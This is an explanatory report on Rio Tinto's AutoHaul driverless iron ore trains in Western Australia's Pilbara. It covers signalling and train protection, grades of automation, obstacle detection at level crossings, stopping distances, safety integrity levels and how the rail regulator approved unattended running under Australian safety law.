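# Driverless Ore Trains and Mine Trucks: Approval, Human Oversight and Safety Record

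## Ore railways and what "driverless" means

Since July 2018, the mining company Rio Tinto has run iron ore trains about 2.4 km long with nobody on board across most of its private railway in the Pilbara, a remote region in the north-west of Western Australia. Heavy-haul railways like this one move very long, heavy trains, usually loaded with a single bulk commodity. Rio Tinto's system, AutoHaul, was the first to run trains on a long-distance heavy-haul railway without a crew on board. Cities had run driverless metros for decades, but those run in tunnels or behind fences, while the Pilbara trains cross public roads and open country.

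### The Pilbara railway

The railway links 16 mines to four ports. It has 1,700 km of track, according to Jackson's November 2019 interview with a senior Rio Tinto rail adviser in *Railway Gazette International*. Rio Tinto formed the network from two older railways, one running inland from the port of Dampier and the other from Cape Lambert, which cross in a rough X. The longest haul, from the Hope Downs mine to Cape Lambert, is about 500 km, and a train typically makes the round trip in 36 hours. Train controllers, who authorise and supervise every movement, work in an operations centre in Perth, some 1,500 km away.

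Rio Tinto runs the mines, the railway and the ports, which simplifies both running the trains and automating them. There are no passenger trains to schedule around. Ore trains have no timetable in the usual sense and can leave as soon as they are loaded, according to *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, engineers at the company that supplied the signalling. Rio Tinto also pays for the automation and keeps whatever it saves, with no separate track owner or train operator to persuade.

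A standard train has 240 wagons. On behalf of the national rail safety regulator, Doggett (2018) gave its load as 28,000 tonnes of ore and its total weight as 35,500 tonnes in *Regulator approval process for autonomous heavy haul freight trains in Australia*. Yusuf and colleagues give 28,000 tonnes as the total weight, but the regulator's figure is more plausible. The line allows 36 tonnes per axle, so 240 four-axle wagons loaded to the limit would weigh 34,560 tonnes without the three locomotives.

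### How a railway keeps trains apart

A train cannot steer around anything, and a loaded ore train needs far more distance to stop than a driver can see. Railways therefore prevent collisions between trains by using several layers of equipment to reserve track in advance, rather than relying on eyesight.

The oldest layer is train detection. Engineers divide the line into sections and pass a small electric current through the rails of each one. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and change the circuit, which marks the section as occupied. The layer above is the interlocking, which *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) defines as the logic that permits only safe, non-conflicting routes. The interlocking blocks a controller's request for a route if it crosses another train's path or if the points (the movable rails at a junction) are set the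 wrong way.

Once the route is secure, the train receives a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. Automatic train protection, which can also run in the background on a train with a driver, enforces this authority. Equipment on the locomotive compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and with the distance left to the end of the authority, and it applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time.

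Automatic train operation is separate equipment that works the throttle and brakes in place of the driver, within the limits that train protection sets. A fault in it may waste fuel or stop a train in an inconvenient place, but it should not be able to cause a collision as long as train protection works.

Rio Tinto had most of this before it ran trains without drivers. Signals sent through the rails had already replaced lineside signals and allowed the company to run trains with one driver instead of two. For AutoHaul, it added the European Train Control System at Level 2, which sends the movement authority to the train by radio. The railway was too busy to close, so, as Jackson describes it, engineers laid the new system over the old one and put a switch in the cab to select between them.

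These layers deal only with other trains, points and speed limits. None of them detects a truck stalled on a level crossing or track undermined by floodwater, so a driverless railway needs separate measures for these and anything else a driver would notice.

### Grades of automation

The railway industry grades automation from 0 to 4. The scale comes from an international standard for urban passenger lines. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reproduces it in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). The table below follows the summary by Athar and colleagues, except for the grade 4 entry on emergencies, which comes from the ORR. The table leaves out passenger doors because ore trains have none.

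| Grade | Name in the standard | Who works throttle and brakes | Who watches the line ahead | Who handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On-sight | Driver | Driver | Staff on board |
| 1 | Non-automated | Driver, under train protection | Driver | Staff on board |
| 2 | Semi-automated | System | Driver | Staff on board |
| 3 | Driverless | System | System | Staff on board |
| 4 | Unattended | System | System | System, control-centre staff, or both |

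In the standard, "driverless" means grade 3, where an attendant still rides on the train. Rio Tinto and the newspapers call AutoHaul driverless to mean grade 4, with nobody on board, and this report uses the word in the same way. A grade 4 train can still have human supervision, since the standard lets people in a control centre deal with emergencies.

The scale was written for metros, so it gives little detail on the hardest duty, which is watching the line. A metro operator can meet that duty largely by keeping people and objects off the track. On an open line, somebody has to show that equipment can detect what a driver would have noticed. Grade 4 has spread slowly from metros to main lines, and *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) attributes this to the problem of perception and of proving that a perception system is safe.

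AutoHaul's onboard equipment has four modes, which correspond to three grades of automation. In passive mode, a driver controls the train and the new signalling protects it. Driver assist adds prompts on how to handle the train efficiently, but the driver is still in control, so both modes are grade 1. In attended operation, which is grade 2, the system drives while a driver on board watches and can take over. Autonomous mode is grade 4. Rio Tinto skipped grade 3 because it would have kept a person on every train and so saved very little.

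In remote driving, by contrast, a person drives the train from a distant desk, using cameras and a data link. *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver* (2024) treats it as a step towards full automation and as a way to recover an unattended train whose automatic driving has failed. Rio Tinto's controllers in Perth do not drive trains this way. If a train breaks down on the main line, the company sends a response team, and a team member can drive it in by hand.

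### Who decides, and by what test

Rio Tinto operates the railway and has primary responsibility for safety. Its main supplier was Ansaldo STS, an Italian signalling company which later became Hitachi Rail STS. Two American firms, Wabtec and New York Air Brake, provided the electronically controlled brakes and the software that calculates how to handle each train.

The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) decides whether a company may run a railway in Australia and on what conditions. It took over from a state office in Western Australia in 2015, partway through the project. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not prosecute. Trade unions represent train drivers and have no formal say in approval, though Rio Tinto began consulting them after finishing a feasibility study in 2011.

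Accreditation is ONRSR's permission to run a railway, and an operator that wants to change what the permission covers must apply for a variation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The law requires the operator to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), but sets no accident rate that a driverless train has to beat. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would be unreasonable, and can leave one out because of cost only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

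### Short closed lines, from 1962

In 1962 the Iron Ore Company of Canada was already running crewless ore trains around the clock near Labrador City, on a 5.7-mile (9 km) line between its Carol Lake mine and a crusher. Old Time Trains' *Carol Mine Railway* calls the line the world's first fully automated railway. It had four trains of 18 cars each, and a round trip took about 80 minutes.

Railway Signaling & Communications' *Automatic Freight Train Is Crewless*, a trade report from October that year, explains the method. Trackside equipment sent pulses of current through the rails, and the pulse rate controlled the train. Seventy-five pulses a minute set the speed at 7.5 mph, 120 at 15 mph and 180 at 30 mph, while 270 made the train reverse. A rate of 37.5 applied the ordinary brakes. A steady current or no current applied the emergency brakes, so a broken rail or a failed transmitter stopped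 the train. The onboard controls cut power at 0.5 mph above the target speed, added power at 0.5 mph below it, and braked at 2 mph above it. An operator at the loading point pressed a button to send off each full train.

AutoHaul works on recognisably the same principle. The track continuously transmits permission to proceed, and the train stops if it no longer receives it. Visitors to the line thought other mines could copy it, and agreed that the labour and political problems would be harder than the technical ones.

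Few railways copied it. At the end of the 1960s, the Muskingum Electric Railroad in Ohio, owned by a power company, began using two automated electric locomotives to haul coal 20 miles (32 km) from a mine to a power station. Its trains never left the company's property. The automation proved unreliable, people often drove the trains in later years, and the line closed in 2002 when the coal ran out. Both railways were short and self-contained. At Carol Lake, an 18-car train of 100-ton wagons carried roughly a fifteenth of what a Pilbara train carries. It ran at no more than 30 mph (48 km/h), while Pilbara trains reach about 75 km/h.

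### AutoHaul's delays, cost and present size

Rio Tinto had considered automatic trains since the 1990s. Its first studies, in 2006 and 2007, led to a trial on the Paraburdoo line. In January 2008 its chief executive, Tom Albanese, described what he called the "mine of the future", with driverless trucks and remotely controlled drills. *Automation Drives 'Mine of the Future'* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reported that the plan also included driverless trains on most of 1,200 km of track. That June Rio Tinto (2008) committed US$371 million and promised driverless running on most of the network within five years. It cited 126 automatic journeys by empty and loaded trains between Paraburdoo and Tom Price as proof that the idea worked.

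A market downturn put the project on hold in 2009 and 2010. Rio Tinto (2012) relaunched it as AutoHaul with a budget of US$518 million. It planned to run the first driverless train in 2014 and complete the project in 2015. The company argued mainly that it could move more ore without buying more trains if trains did not stop to change drivers. It estimated that this would add two hours of running time per train per day.

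It missed those dates by years. Workshops had to refit more than 200 locomotives and 13,000 wagons with new brakes while the railway ran at full capacity, and the software was late. "There was an underestimation of the mechanical work," the head of the iron ore division said in a June 2016 interview carried in Engineering News' *World's biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains*. The delay cost money. It also led Rio Tinto to cut its 2017 production forecast from 350 million tonnes to between 330 and 340 million, according to the International Railway Journal's *Rio Tinto Pilbara train automation project delayed*.

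BHP and Fortescue, which run their own ore railways in the Pilbara, both said in 2016 that they had no plans for driverless trains, or none for the near future. One analyst told Engineering News that rail made up only about $2 of the cost of a tonne of ore, which left little to save. In *Are there "fatal flaws" in Rio Tinto's driverless trains plan?* (RTBU Express, 2016), the Rail, Tram and Bus Union doubted that stopping and restarting a train to change drivers could take up to an hour.

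By early 2018 Rio Tinto had approved spending of US$940 million. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's robot train budget soars above $1bn*, whose headline figure is in Australian dollars, put that at 81 per cent over the 2012 budget and attributed the increase to the delays. Some of the extra money probably also went on equipping a larger fleet, since the railway had 148 locomotives and 9,400 ore wagons in the 2012 announcement, and 224 and 13,000 by 2019.

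Attended running began in early 2017. ONRSR approved unattended running in May 2018, and the first driverless ore train ran from Tom Price to Cape Lambert on 10 July. 51 of the railway's 57 trainsets were running without crews by February 2019. Rio Tinto left out the other six because their rolling stock was near the end of its life. Yusuf and colleagues reported that AutoHaul trains had covered more than 11 million km by 2020. The network has grown since then. The company's head of rail and ports puts its length at 2,000 km in *Monash Institute of Railway Technology and Rio Tinto sign railway research*, Monash University's announcement of a research contract.

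"Driverless" describes the main line and most of the mines, but not the whole journey. Jackson reported in 2019 that drivers still took the trains through the ports and coastal yards and through the loading stations at two mines. They also drove the extra locomotives that push trains up the steep grades serving three other mines.

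## Replacing what the driver does

When Rio Tinto took drivers off its trains, software and trackside equipment took over most of their work. People in a control room or a road vehicle do the rest. The table shows who or what does each task on the main line.

| Driver's task | What replaces it on AutoHaul |
|---|---|
| Obeying the movement authority and speed limits | Train protection on the locomotive |
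| Working the throttle and brakes | Train operation software |
| Handling a long train over crests and dips | A program that plans ahead from a stored profile of the line |
| Watching level crossings | Lasers and cameras at the crossing |
| Watching the rest of the line | No forward detection in the original design, only an impact detector |
| Warning people | Lights and barriers at crossings, and a horn that the onboard computer can sound |
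| Noticing defects | Trackside detectors and staff in Perth |
| Dealing with a breakdown | Response teams who travel to the train |

### Separate systems for protection and driving

AutoHaul separates safety-critical equipment, which railways call "vital", from the equipment that drives the train. On the locomotive, the ATP-DIVA unit provides train protection. A second unit, ATO-C, works the throttle and brakes, following a plan from the Driving Strategy Engine software. Jackson describes the same division at the operations centre in Perth. A Vital Safety Server manages train movements together with the radio block centres, the computers that issue movement authorities, and a separate Automation Server runs the driving.

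Separating the protection layer from the driving software lets engineers improve how the trains drive without proving the whole system safe again, as long as the protection layer does not rely on that software for anything.

It also let Rio Tinto use a published standard, the European Train Control System at Level 2, for the protection layer, which is the part that matters most. Europe still has no settled standard for driving an unattended train. The European rail agency's requirements for automatic operation, ERA (2024), divide the system in the same way, but the agreed text covers only grades 1 and 2. The document includes the requirements for grades 3 and 4 "for information" while work on them continues. By 2024, Rio Tinto had been running trains for six years on driving software from its own suppliers.

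### One trip from mine to port

At most mines the train loads with nobody on board. According to Railway Technology, Hitachi Rail and Rio Tinto planned to load trains automatically, back to back, at the newer Gudai-Darri mine. A driver who has prepared a train calls the control centre, sets up the data connection and switches the locomotive to automatic. The driver then climbs down and enables automatic operation with an outside switch, so the last person is off the train before it can leave. Blue lights on the cab roof show that the train is in automatic mode, and small red and green lights beside the steps show ground staff whether it is safe to board.

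A train controller in Perth sets the route, the interlocking checks it, and the train receives its movement authority by radio. After that, the train "makes its own decisions", Lido Costa, principal engineer on the project, told Rio Tinto's website. On single track, it may have to wait in a passing loop for another train to go by.

Bankers, the extra locomotives that push loaded trains up steep grades, still had drivers in 2019. The first autonomous bankers date from 2020, according to *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022), a presentation by a Rio Tinto signalling engineer. A driver boards at the coastal yard and takes the train through the port.

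All of this depends on radio. Rio Tinto's own data radio network carries the messages on the main line, with a satellite link as backup, and mobile broadband carries them in the yards and ports. The European standard provides for a timer in case the messages stop. Each railway sets the timer's length and chooses whether the onboard equipment makes an emergency stop, applies the ordinary brakes or does nothing when time runs out. Even if the equipment does nothing, the train can run only to the end of the authority it already holds.

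If the train brakes to a stop and no new authority arrives, its permission to move ends where it is standing. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, then tells the driver to check the radio settings and call the signaller. A driverless train has nobody aboard to do this, so staff must restore the connection remotely or travel to the locomotive. Losing contact should therefore not cause a collision, but a network fault could strand several trains far from anyone who can restart them.

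### Crests, dips and couplings

A 240-wagon train stretches and bunches as it moves because each coupling has a little free play. When the train passes over a crest, the front runs downhill while the rear is still climbing. Gravity pulls the two halves apart, and the couplings near the top take the greatest strain.

When the 35,500-tonne train in Doggett's figures is halfway over a crest with a 1% slope on each side, gravity pulls each half downhill with a force equal to 1% of its weight. Each half weighs 17,750 tonnes, so the coupling at the top has to hold the equivalent of about 178 tonnes hanging from it, even if the locomotives are coasting. If they are pulling, about half of their force is added to this load, because half the train's mass is behind that coupling. If the driver or the software keeps full power on as the front goes over the top, the coupling can break.

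Dips cause the opposite problem. The rear of the train runs down and bunches up against the front. When the locomotives pull away up the far side, the free play between the wagons comes out with a jerk. A good driver learns where to ease off and where to add power, often well before the locomotive reaches the spot.

Rio Tinto reduced these forces by switching to electronically controlled brakes, which receive the command by wire and act together along the whole train. Conventional train brakes respond to a drop in air pressure that travels down a pipe from the locomotive, so the front wagons start braking first and the rear ones push into them.

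The Driving Strategy Engine, which does the planning, developed from LEADER, a program that New York Air Brake first sold to advise drivers. LEADER uses the track profile, the train's make-up and its GPS position to plan ahead, so that the train holds the desired speed with little fuel and low forces between wagons. *Computer runs train at test track, NYAB announces* (Cotey, 2019) reports that it can command the throttle, the locomotives' own brakes, the wagon brakes and the dynamic brake, which slows the train through its electric motors.

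The software drives more consistently than people do. Rio Tinto told Jackson that times on one section, which takes about 25 minutes, used to vary by about five minutes either way from driver to driver, but vary by 30 seconds under automatic operation.

There is less evidence that it prevents broken couplings. In Progressive Railroading's *New York Air Brake* (2015), a New York Air Brake manager said that LEADER had "never broken a train" in more than 800,000 trips. That is a supplier's claim, made three years before the fully automatic version went into service in the Pilbara. Earlier versions advised drivers or worked only some of the controls, so the drivers were partly responsible for that record.

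The software's task was also easier than it would be on most freight railways, because Rio Tinto's trains are so alike. In 2020 Yusuf and colleagues still listed three future improvements: handling different numbers of leading locomotives, locomotives placed along the train, and wagons of different weights.

### How far a train takes to stop

If a train slows at a steady rate, its stopping distance is d = v²/(2a), where v is its speed in metres per second and a is the rate at which it slows. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

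Hughes gives the stopping distance of a loaded train of about 37,000 tonnes as "700m+", without stating the speed. If the train starts braking at 75 km/h (20.8 m/s), about the fastest the trains go, the formula gives an average deceleration of 0.31 m/s². On a 1% descent, gravity reduces this by about 0.10 m/s². The table compares this with an assumed weaker braking rate of 0.15 m/s².

| Deceleration on level track | Stopping distance from 75 km/h, level | On a 1% descent |
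|---|---|---|
| 0.31 m/s² (from the 700 m figure) | 0.7 km | 1.0 km |
| 0.15 m/s² (assumed) | 1.4 km | 4.2 km |

Halving the braking force roughly doubles the stopping distance on level track but quadruples it on the descent, because gravity cancels out most of the reduced braking force.

The ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) provides a rough check on the 700 m figure from BHP's railway, also in the Pilbara. In November 2018 a loaded train of 268 wagons was going downhill at 60 km/h when its emergency braking came on automatically. It stopped about two minutes later. Slowing steadily from that speed over two minutes would take 1 km, at a net deceleration of 0.14 m/s². The ATSB gives the times only to the nearest minute, so the distance could be from about 0.5 to 1.5 km. Even so, 700 m looks more like a minimum stopping distance for a loaded ore train than a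 typical one.

### What a driver's lookout can prevent

Suppose a driver travelling at 75 km/h sees a car on the track 300 m ahead. Without braking, the train would reach it in 14 seconds. If the driver immediately brakes at the full 0.31 m/s², the train still hits the car after 16 seconds, at about 57 km/h. Each second the driver takes to react uses up another 21 m. Hughes calls drivers' attempts to intervene "rarely successful".

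A driver can occasionally prevent a collision or an injury. On a long straight in daylight, a driver may see a stalled truck from well over a kilometre away and stop in time. At closer range, sounding the horn may get a person or an animal off the track, and two extra seconds may be enough for someone to climb out of a car. Without a driver, these chances are lost unless something else detects the obstacle.

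The driver also reports collisions. A train this heavy can hit a car and keep going without derailing, and Hughes asks how anyone would know about a collision in such a remote place. Rio Tinto fitted every locomotive with an impact detector and a video recorder, which replace the driver's report but do not prevent collisions. If the detector registers a collision, the train stops automatically, and a controller in Perth reviews the recording before deciding whether it may proceed.

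Hughes counts 5,843 near misses and 244 collisions at level crossings across Australia in five years, so most of the warning signs come from events that do not trigger an impact detector. With nobody in the cab, Rio Tinto has to detect near misses with its cameras and crossing equipment.

### Level crossings

Rio Tinto put its obstacle detection at the crossings, where it can find a stalled vehicle while the train is still far away. Active crossings have warning equipment that responds to trains. Yusuf and colleagues counted 42 of them on the network in 2020, and by 2022 Hughes counted 57, 47 of them on the AutoHaul part. The public can reach them, and some are on major highways. Passive crossings, which have no such equipment, have gates.

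As a train approaches an active crossing, lights flash and barriers come down. Two cameras, one on each side, switch on so that controllers can watch from Perth, and street lights help them see at night. Laser scanners check the area between the barriers. If they detect something, the system shortens the train's movement authority to end before the crossing, and train protection stops the train. The train receives a new authority once the crossing is clear.

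This works only if the vehicle is already on the crossing while the train still has room to stop. A train at 75 km/h covers 700 m in 34 seconds. If a car drives onto the crossing when the train is closer than that, the scanners can trigger the brakes and reduce the force of the impact, but they cannot prevent it. Hughes says the system does not prevent a collision when a vehicle enters the crossing at the same time as the train, but a driver would not prevent one either.

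Hughes reports "no true success" for the laser scanners because Rio Tinto had been fortunate enough not to need them, but they had intervened. When a truck stayed on one crossing too long, the train stopped about 55 m short. Another train made an automatic emergency brake application after a vehicle drove around the barriers. The scanners also detect maintenance vehicles that use a crossing to get onto the rails, and hold back trains on the adjacent line. These cases show that the scanners can detect a vehicle and trigger a train's brakes, but not how often they miss something.

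False alarms are the other difficulty. Hughes lists wildlife, vegetation, dust, low sun, maintenance workers, trains on the next track and the reflective barriers as challenges for the lasers. Needless stops would delay ore, but less sensitive scanners could miss a real obstruction. Hughes also lists a move to parts with a safety integrity level, a formal rating of how reliably equipment performs a safety function. This suggests that some of the detection equipment in use in 2022 had no such rating.

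The crossing equipment can fail too. A driver approaching a crossing with dead warning lights might notice and slow down. Rio Tinto monitors the lights, the position of the barriers and how much warning time road users get. Damage once put out one circuit of flashing lights, and the system detected the fault and stopped the train before it reached the crossing.

### The line between crossings

Away from the crossings, the original system had no equipment to detect an obstacle ahead of the train. Fallen rocks, cattle or a person on the track would go unnoticed until the train hit them.

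Rio Tinto has been looking for a way to fill this gap. Railway Technology reported that the company planned to add a "forward-looking capability" by trialling cameras and image-recognition software from an Israeli company, Rail Vision. Tests of this system and a rival one from the Australian company 4Tel had covered about 10,000 km by May 2023, according to Hitachi Rail's *Australia* (2023). The 4Tel system combines cameras with other sensors, and Hughes shows it recording a person on the track and a car on a crossing in a cloud of dust or fog.

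Forward detection could restore the early warning that a driver gives on a straight stretch. To prevent a collision, it would have to recognise an obstacle from at least 700 m away and tell a person from a kangaroo or a shadow. At shorter range it could still sound the horn, brake and send a report. Ten thousand kilometres is enough to show whether the equipment works in heat and dust, but very little for measuring how often the software misses a person, because people are seldom on the track.

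Track workers are the people who most need warning of an approaching train. Rio Tinto had protected them electronically for about 20 years before AutoHaul. It built this protection into the new control system, with satellite positioning as a second way to track trains and staff. Some jobs still relied on a lookout, a colleague who watches for trains and calls the others off the line. Drivers had helped by sounding the horn when they saw people working.

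Rio Tinto was developing a partial replacement, according to ONRSR. Workers would place a transponder, a small electronic marker, on the track some distance before the worksite. When a train passed over it, the onboard computer would sound the horn and flash the lights. This would warn a crew at a planned worksite but not someone who had wandered onto the line elsewhere. ONRSR also lists a feasibility study of forward-looking cameras, including infrared cameras for use at night.

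### Defects and breakdowns

A driver in the cab can see or feel only a small part of what goes wrong in a train 2.4 km long, so railways had trackside detectors long before they considered removing the crew. Heat sensors measure the temperature of axle bearings and wheels as they pass, because an overheated bearing can seize and break the axle. Other sensors detect loose equipment dragging along the track. On crewed trains, the driver responds to the alarms.

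AutoHaul responds to faults automatically. It stops the train for dragging equipment. For a hot bearing, Jackson says it limits the train to 40 km/h until the next defined stopping point, while Yusuf and colleagues list hot-bearing alarms among the events that stop the train. The response may depend on how hot the bearing is. According to Costa, equipment on the train also detects broken couplings and stops the train. In Perth, a team that Rio Tinto calls asset health evaluators monitors the alarms from each locomotive and arranges repairs. Monash University's research contract with the company includes analysing this kind of data in real time to find faults earlier.

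In most of these cases, somebody still has to go to the train. A driver could walk back along the wagons as soon as the train stopped, but Rio Tinto's response teams, which include former drivers, have to travel from bases around the network. They look for the fault, make minor repairs and restart automatic operation if they can. The work can be dangerous. Mining Review's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry* reported that in the early hours of 13 May 2024, five rescuers trying to fix a broken-down locomotive had to get clear because an automated ore train was about to run into the back of the broken-down train.

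A stopped train also has to stay where it is. The BHP train that braked from 60 km/h in 2018 stopped because an electrical connector between two wagons came apart. Its electronic brakes held the wagons on battery power for 60 minutes, after which the units shut down and released the brakes, as designed. The driver had not moved a handle that would have emptied the air pipe and held the brakes by air pressure. He was outside applying handbrakes, wagon by wagon, when the train rolled away. It ran for 91 km and reached 162 km/h before controllers deliberately derailed it. The ATSB found that the train protection system had detected the movement and sent a brake command, but could not empty the pipe.

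On that train, safety depended on one action by a person in the cab. A driverless train with the same brake design would need equipment to empty the air pipe automatically. Otherwise, a response team would have to reach the train and secure it within the hour.

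## Building the argument that an empty cab is safe enough

When Rio Tinto asked to run trains with nobody on board, it had made only a few test journeys that way. Doggett lists "no precedent" among the difficulties facing the regulator, ONRSR, and describes "robust internal debates" there over moving from attended to driverless trains. The decision depended on the company's safety argument and on evidence that it had the competence and capacity to manage the risks.

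### How a safety case is put together

The work starts with a list of hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, such as two trains in one section of track. Engineers, drivers, controllers and maintenance staff go through the operation piece by piece, asking what would happen if a message arrived late, a sensor read zero or someone did two steps in the wrong order. They also add hazards identified from past accidents.

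The team then estimates how likely each hazard is and how much harm it could do, and assigns controls to it. If a control is equipment, the team sets a maximum tolerable rate of dangerous failures, and the supplier has to show that the equipment meets it. If a control is a procedure, the operator has to show that staff know it and can carry it out under pressure. Australian law also requires a detailed record of the risk assessment, including the operator's reasons for rejecting any controls.

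An independent safety assessor, a specialist from outside the design team, then checks the argument and a sample of the evidence. Designers tend to test for the failures they have already thought of, so a good assessor looks for hazards they missed and assumptions that are too optimistic. The operator remains legally responsible whatever the assessor concludes.

Three European standards describe this process for railways. EN 50126 covers the whole life of a system, EN 50128 covers software, and EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling. Australia had few such standards of its own when Rio Tinto was preparing its argument, and Doggett lists choosing suitable safety standards as another difficulty. After a 2018 accident involving remote-control equipment, the ATSB's *System safety assurance guidance for the Australian rail industry* found that the industry had limited practical guidance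 on assuring complex systems. An Australian standard calling for independent validation of changes that significantly affect safety came out in November 2018, six months after ONRSR approved AutoHaul. A standard on system safety followed in 2021.

In March 2019 ONRSR also warned operators that safe service on one railway is not evidence that a product will be safe on another. The warning applies to AutoHaul's train protection, which follows a European standard. European trains are much shorter and lighter than Pilbara ore trains, so years of safe use in Europe are weak evidence that the equipment will brake an ore train early enough.

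### Safety integrity levels

EN 50129 grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of tolerable rates for dangerous failures. The last column below converts the rates into years of continuous running by one unit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
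| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Only dangerous failures count towards a SIL target. A SIL 4 unit can stop the train needlessly every few months and still meet it, because a stopped train is normally safe.

These rates suit hardware, which wears out or breaks at random. Software does not wear out, and a programming mistake produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions occur. The standards therefore require particular working methods at each level, such as having someone other than the programmer check the code. A SIL 4 label on software means that the developers followed the strictest of these methods, not that anyone has measured a rate of one failure in 100 million hours.

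### One hazard worked through

Suppose a loaded train has stopped on the main line and another is following it. The hazard is that the second train enters the section the first one occupies. The table lists the main ways this could happen.

| Cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Train detection misses the stopped train | A circuit that shows "occupied" if it loses power | Failure analysis and inspection records |
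| The interlocking or radio block centre issues an authority that runs too far | Duplicated computers that must agree | SIL 4 assessment |
| Equipment on the second train misjudges its speed or position | Duplicated computers and sensors | SIL 4 assessment |
| The brakes are weaker than the equipment assumes | A safety margin in the braking calculation | Tests with loaded trains on steep descents |
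| Staff send the second train in to rescue the first | Speed limits and agreed procedures | Training records and rehearsals |

A track circuit can miss a train if rust or dirt insulates the wheels from the rails, making the section appear empty. ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report 2022–2023* lists a track-circuit fault at Armadale in Western Australia as a "wrong side" failure, the industry's term for a failure that leaves the railway less safe instead of stopping trains.

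The first three causes are equipment failures, so engineers can give them a numerical target. As an illustration, suppose the operator runs fifty trains around the clock and will accept one such event in 250 years. The trains accumulate about 440,000 train-hours a year, or 110 million in 250 years, so the tolerable rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per train-hour. Any of the three failures could cause the event by itself, so their rates add. Dividing the tolerable rate equally gives each failure a target of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per train-hour, which is in the SIL 4 band.

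No single computer is that reliable, so suppliers use two and stop the train if they disagree. If each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵), and they compare results every second (T = 1/3,600 of an hour), both will fail within the same second at a rate of about 2λ²T, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour. That is far below the target, but it assumes the computers fail independently. If one failure in a thousand affects both at once, because of a power surge or a shared design fault, the rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, about three times the target. The assessor should spend more time on what the two computers have in common than on how often each one fails.

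The last two causes have no SIL. Brake performance depends on maintenance and the slope of the line, and the rescue depends on staff, because they have deliberately overridden the protection that would otherwise keep the trains apart.

### What the law adds to the target

In Australia, an operator that meets a target rate must still ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP). This duty comes from section 52 of the Rail Safety National Law. Under section 46, the operator must eliminate each risk if that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise minimise it. These duties applied in the Pilbara through Western Australia's *Rail Safety National Law (WA) Act 2015*. *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), a guideline from the regulator, ONRSR, adds that the duty covers even small risks.

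Section 47 lists what the operator must weigh:

- how likely the harm is
- how serious it could be
- what the operator knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and ways of reducing it
- which measures are available and suitable
- after all of these, the cost

The operator's own finances are irrelevant. According to ONRSR, a company that cannot afford a reasonably practicable measure should not carry on the activity. The Rail Industry Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, also tells operators in its *Safe Decisions Guideline* (2019) to leave societal concern out when deciding whether the law requires a measure. Under this guidance, public unease about empty cabs would not oblige Rio Tinto to add safety measures, though the company could choose to add them to protect its business.

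The law gives no figure for when a cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. As a starting point, ONRSR cites evidence to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. That evidence suggested accepting costs of up to three times the safety benefit for workers, and for the public about twice the benefit where the risk is low and ten times where it is high. ONRSR also considers A$5 million a credible value for preventing one death.

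These figures can be used to test the most obvious measure, keeping the drivers. If staffing 50 trains around the clock takes 250 drivers at A$200,000 a year each, keeping them costs A$50 million a year. Even with a multiplier of ten, they would have to prevent about one death a year to justify the cost. According to ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report 2017–2018*, four members of the public died that year in collisions between trains and road vehicles at level crossings, across all the railways ONRSR regulated. A driver can seldom stop in time to prevent such a collision, so it is implausible that drivers on a single railway would save one life a year.

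Forward-looking cameras are harder to rule out. If they cost A$20 million over ten years, they would have to prevent two deaths in that time to justify the cost with a multiplier of two, but only 0.4 with a multiplier of ten. Whether they can be ruled out therefore depends on the multiplier, which a court might set differently.

It can also change over time. ONRSR expects operators to review their decisions when new measures become available or costs change. If Rio Tinto's trials of obstacle detection succeed, the company will have to consider fitting it, even if leaving it out was reasonable in 2018.

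### The driver as a safeguard and as a person at risk

Removing the driver takes away a safety control, which ONRSR accepts only in limited circumstances. Its guidance on what it calls "reverse SFAIRP" goes back to 2014, so it was available when Rio Tinto made its case. An operator may drop a control if newer ones have made it much less useful, but not just to cut costs without considering whether keeping the control is reasonably practicable.

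Rio Tinto wanted to save time and money, so it had to show that a driver would add little safety beyond what the new equipment provided. The argument is strong for a vehicle stalled on a level crossing, because the laser scanners detect it well before a driver could. It is weaker for a person on the open line, where the original system had no forward detection. There, the company had to argue that a driver could rarely stop in time, and point to the cost of keeping one.

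ONRSR's *Identifying Rail Safety Work Under the RSNL* explains that the section 52 duty covers any person, including railway workers, so it also protects the driver. A derailment that might have killed a driver does less harm when the cab is empty, and the operator can count that as a benefit in the safety case.

The operator cannot simply subtract this benefit from the added risk to other people. Suppose removing drivers prevents one crew death every 50 years but causes one motorist death every 100 years. Total deaths fall, but the operator still has to do whatever is reasonably practicable to protect motorists. ONRSR rejects the idea that an operator can do less about one risk because another is higher.

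The benefit to workers is also limited. On the railways that ONRSR regulated, no railway worker died at work in 2017–18 and three died in 2022–23. One was a train driver, struck by an object after stepping onto the outside walkway of a moving locomotive. Another was operating a road-rail vehicle, and the third was struck by moving locomotives while walking across the track in a Pilbara yard. Of these three jobs, an empty cab eliminates only the driver's, and response teams still have to work beside the track.

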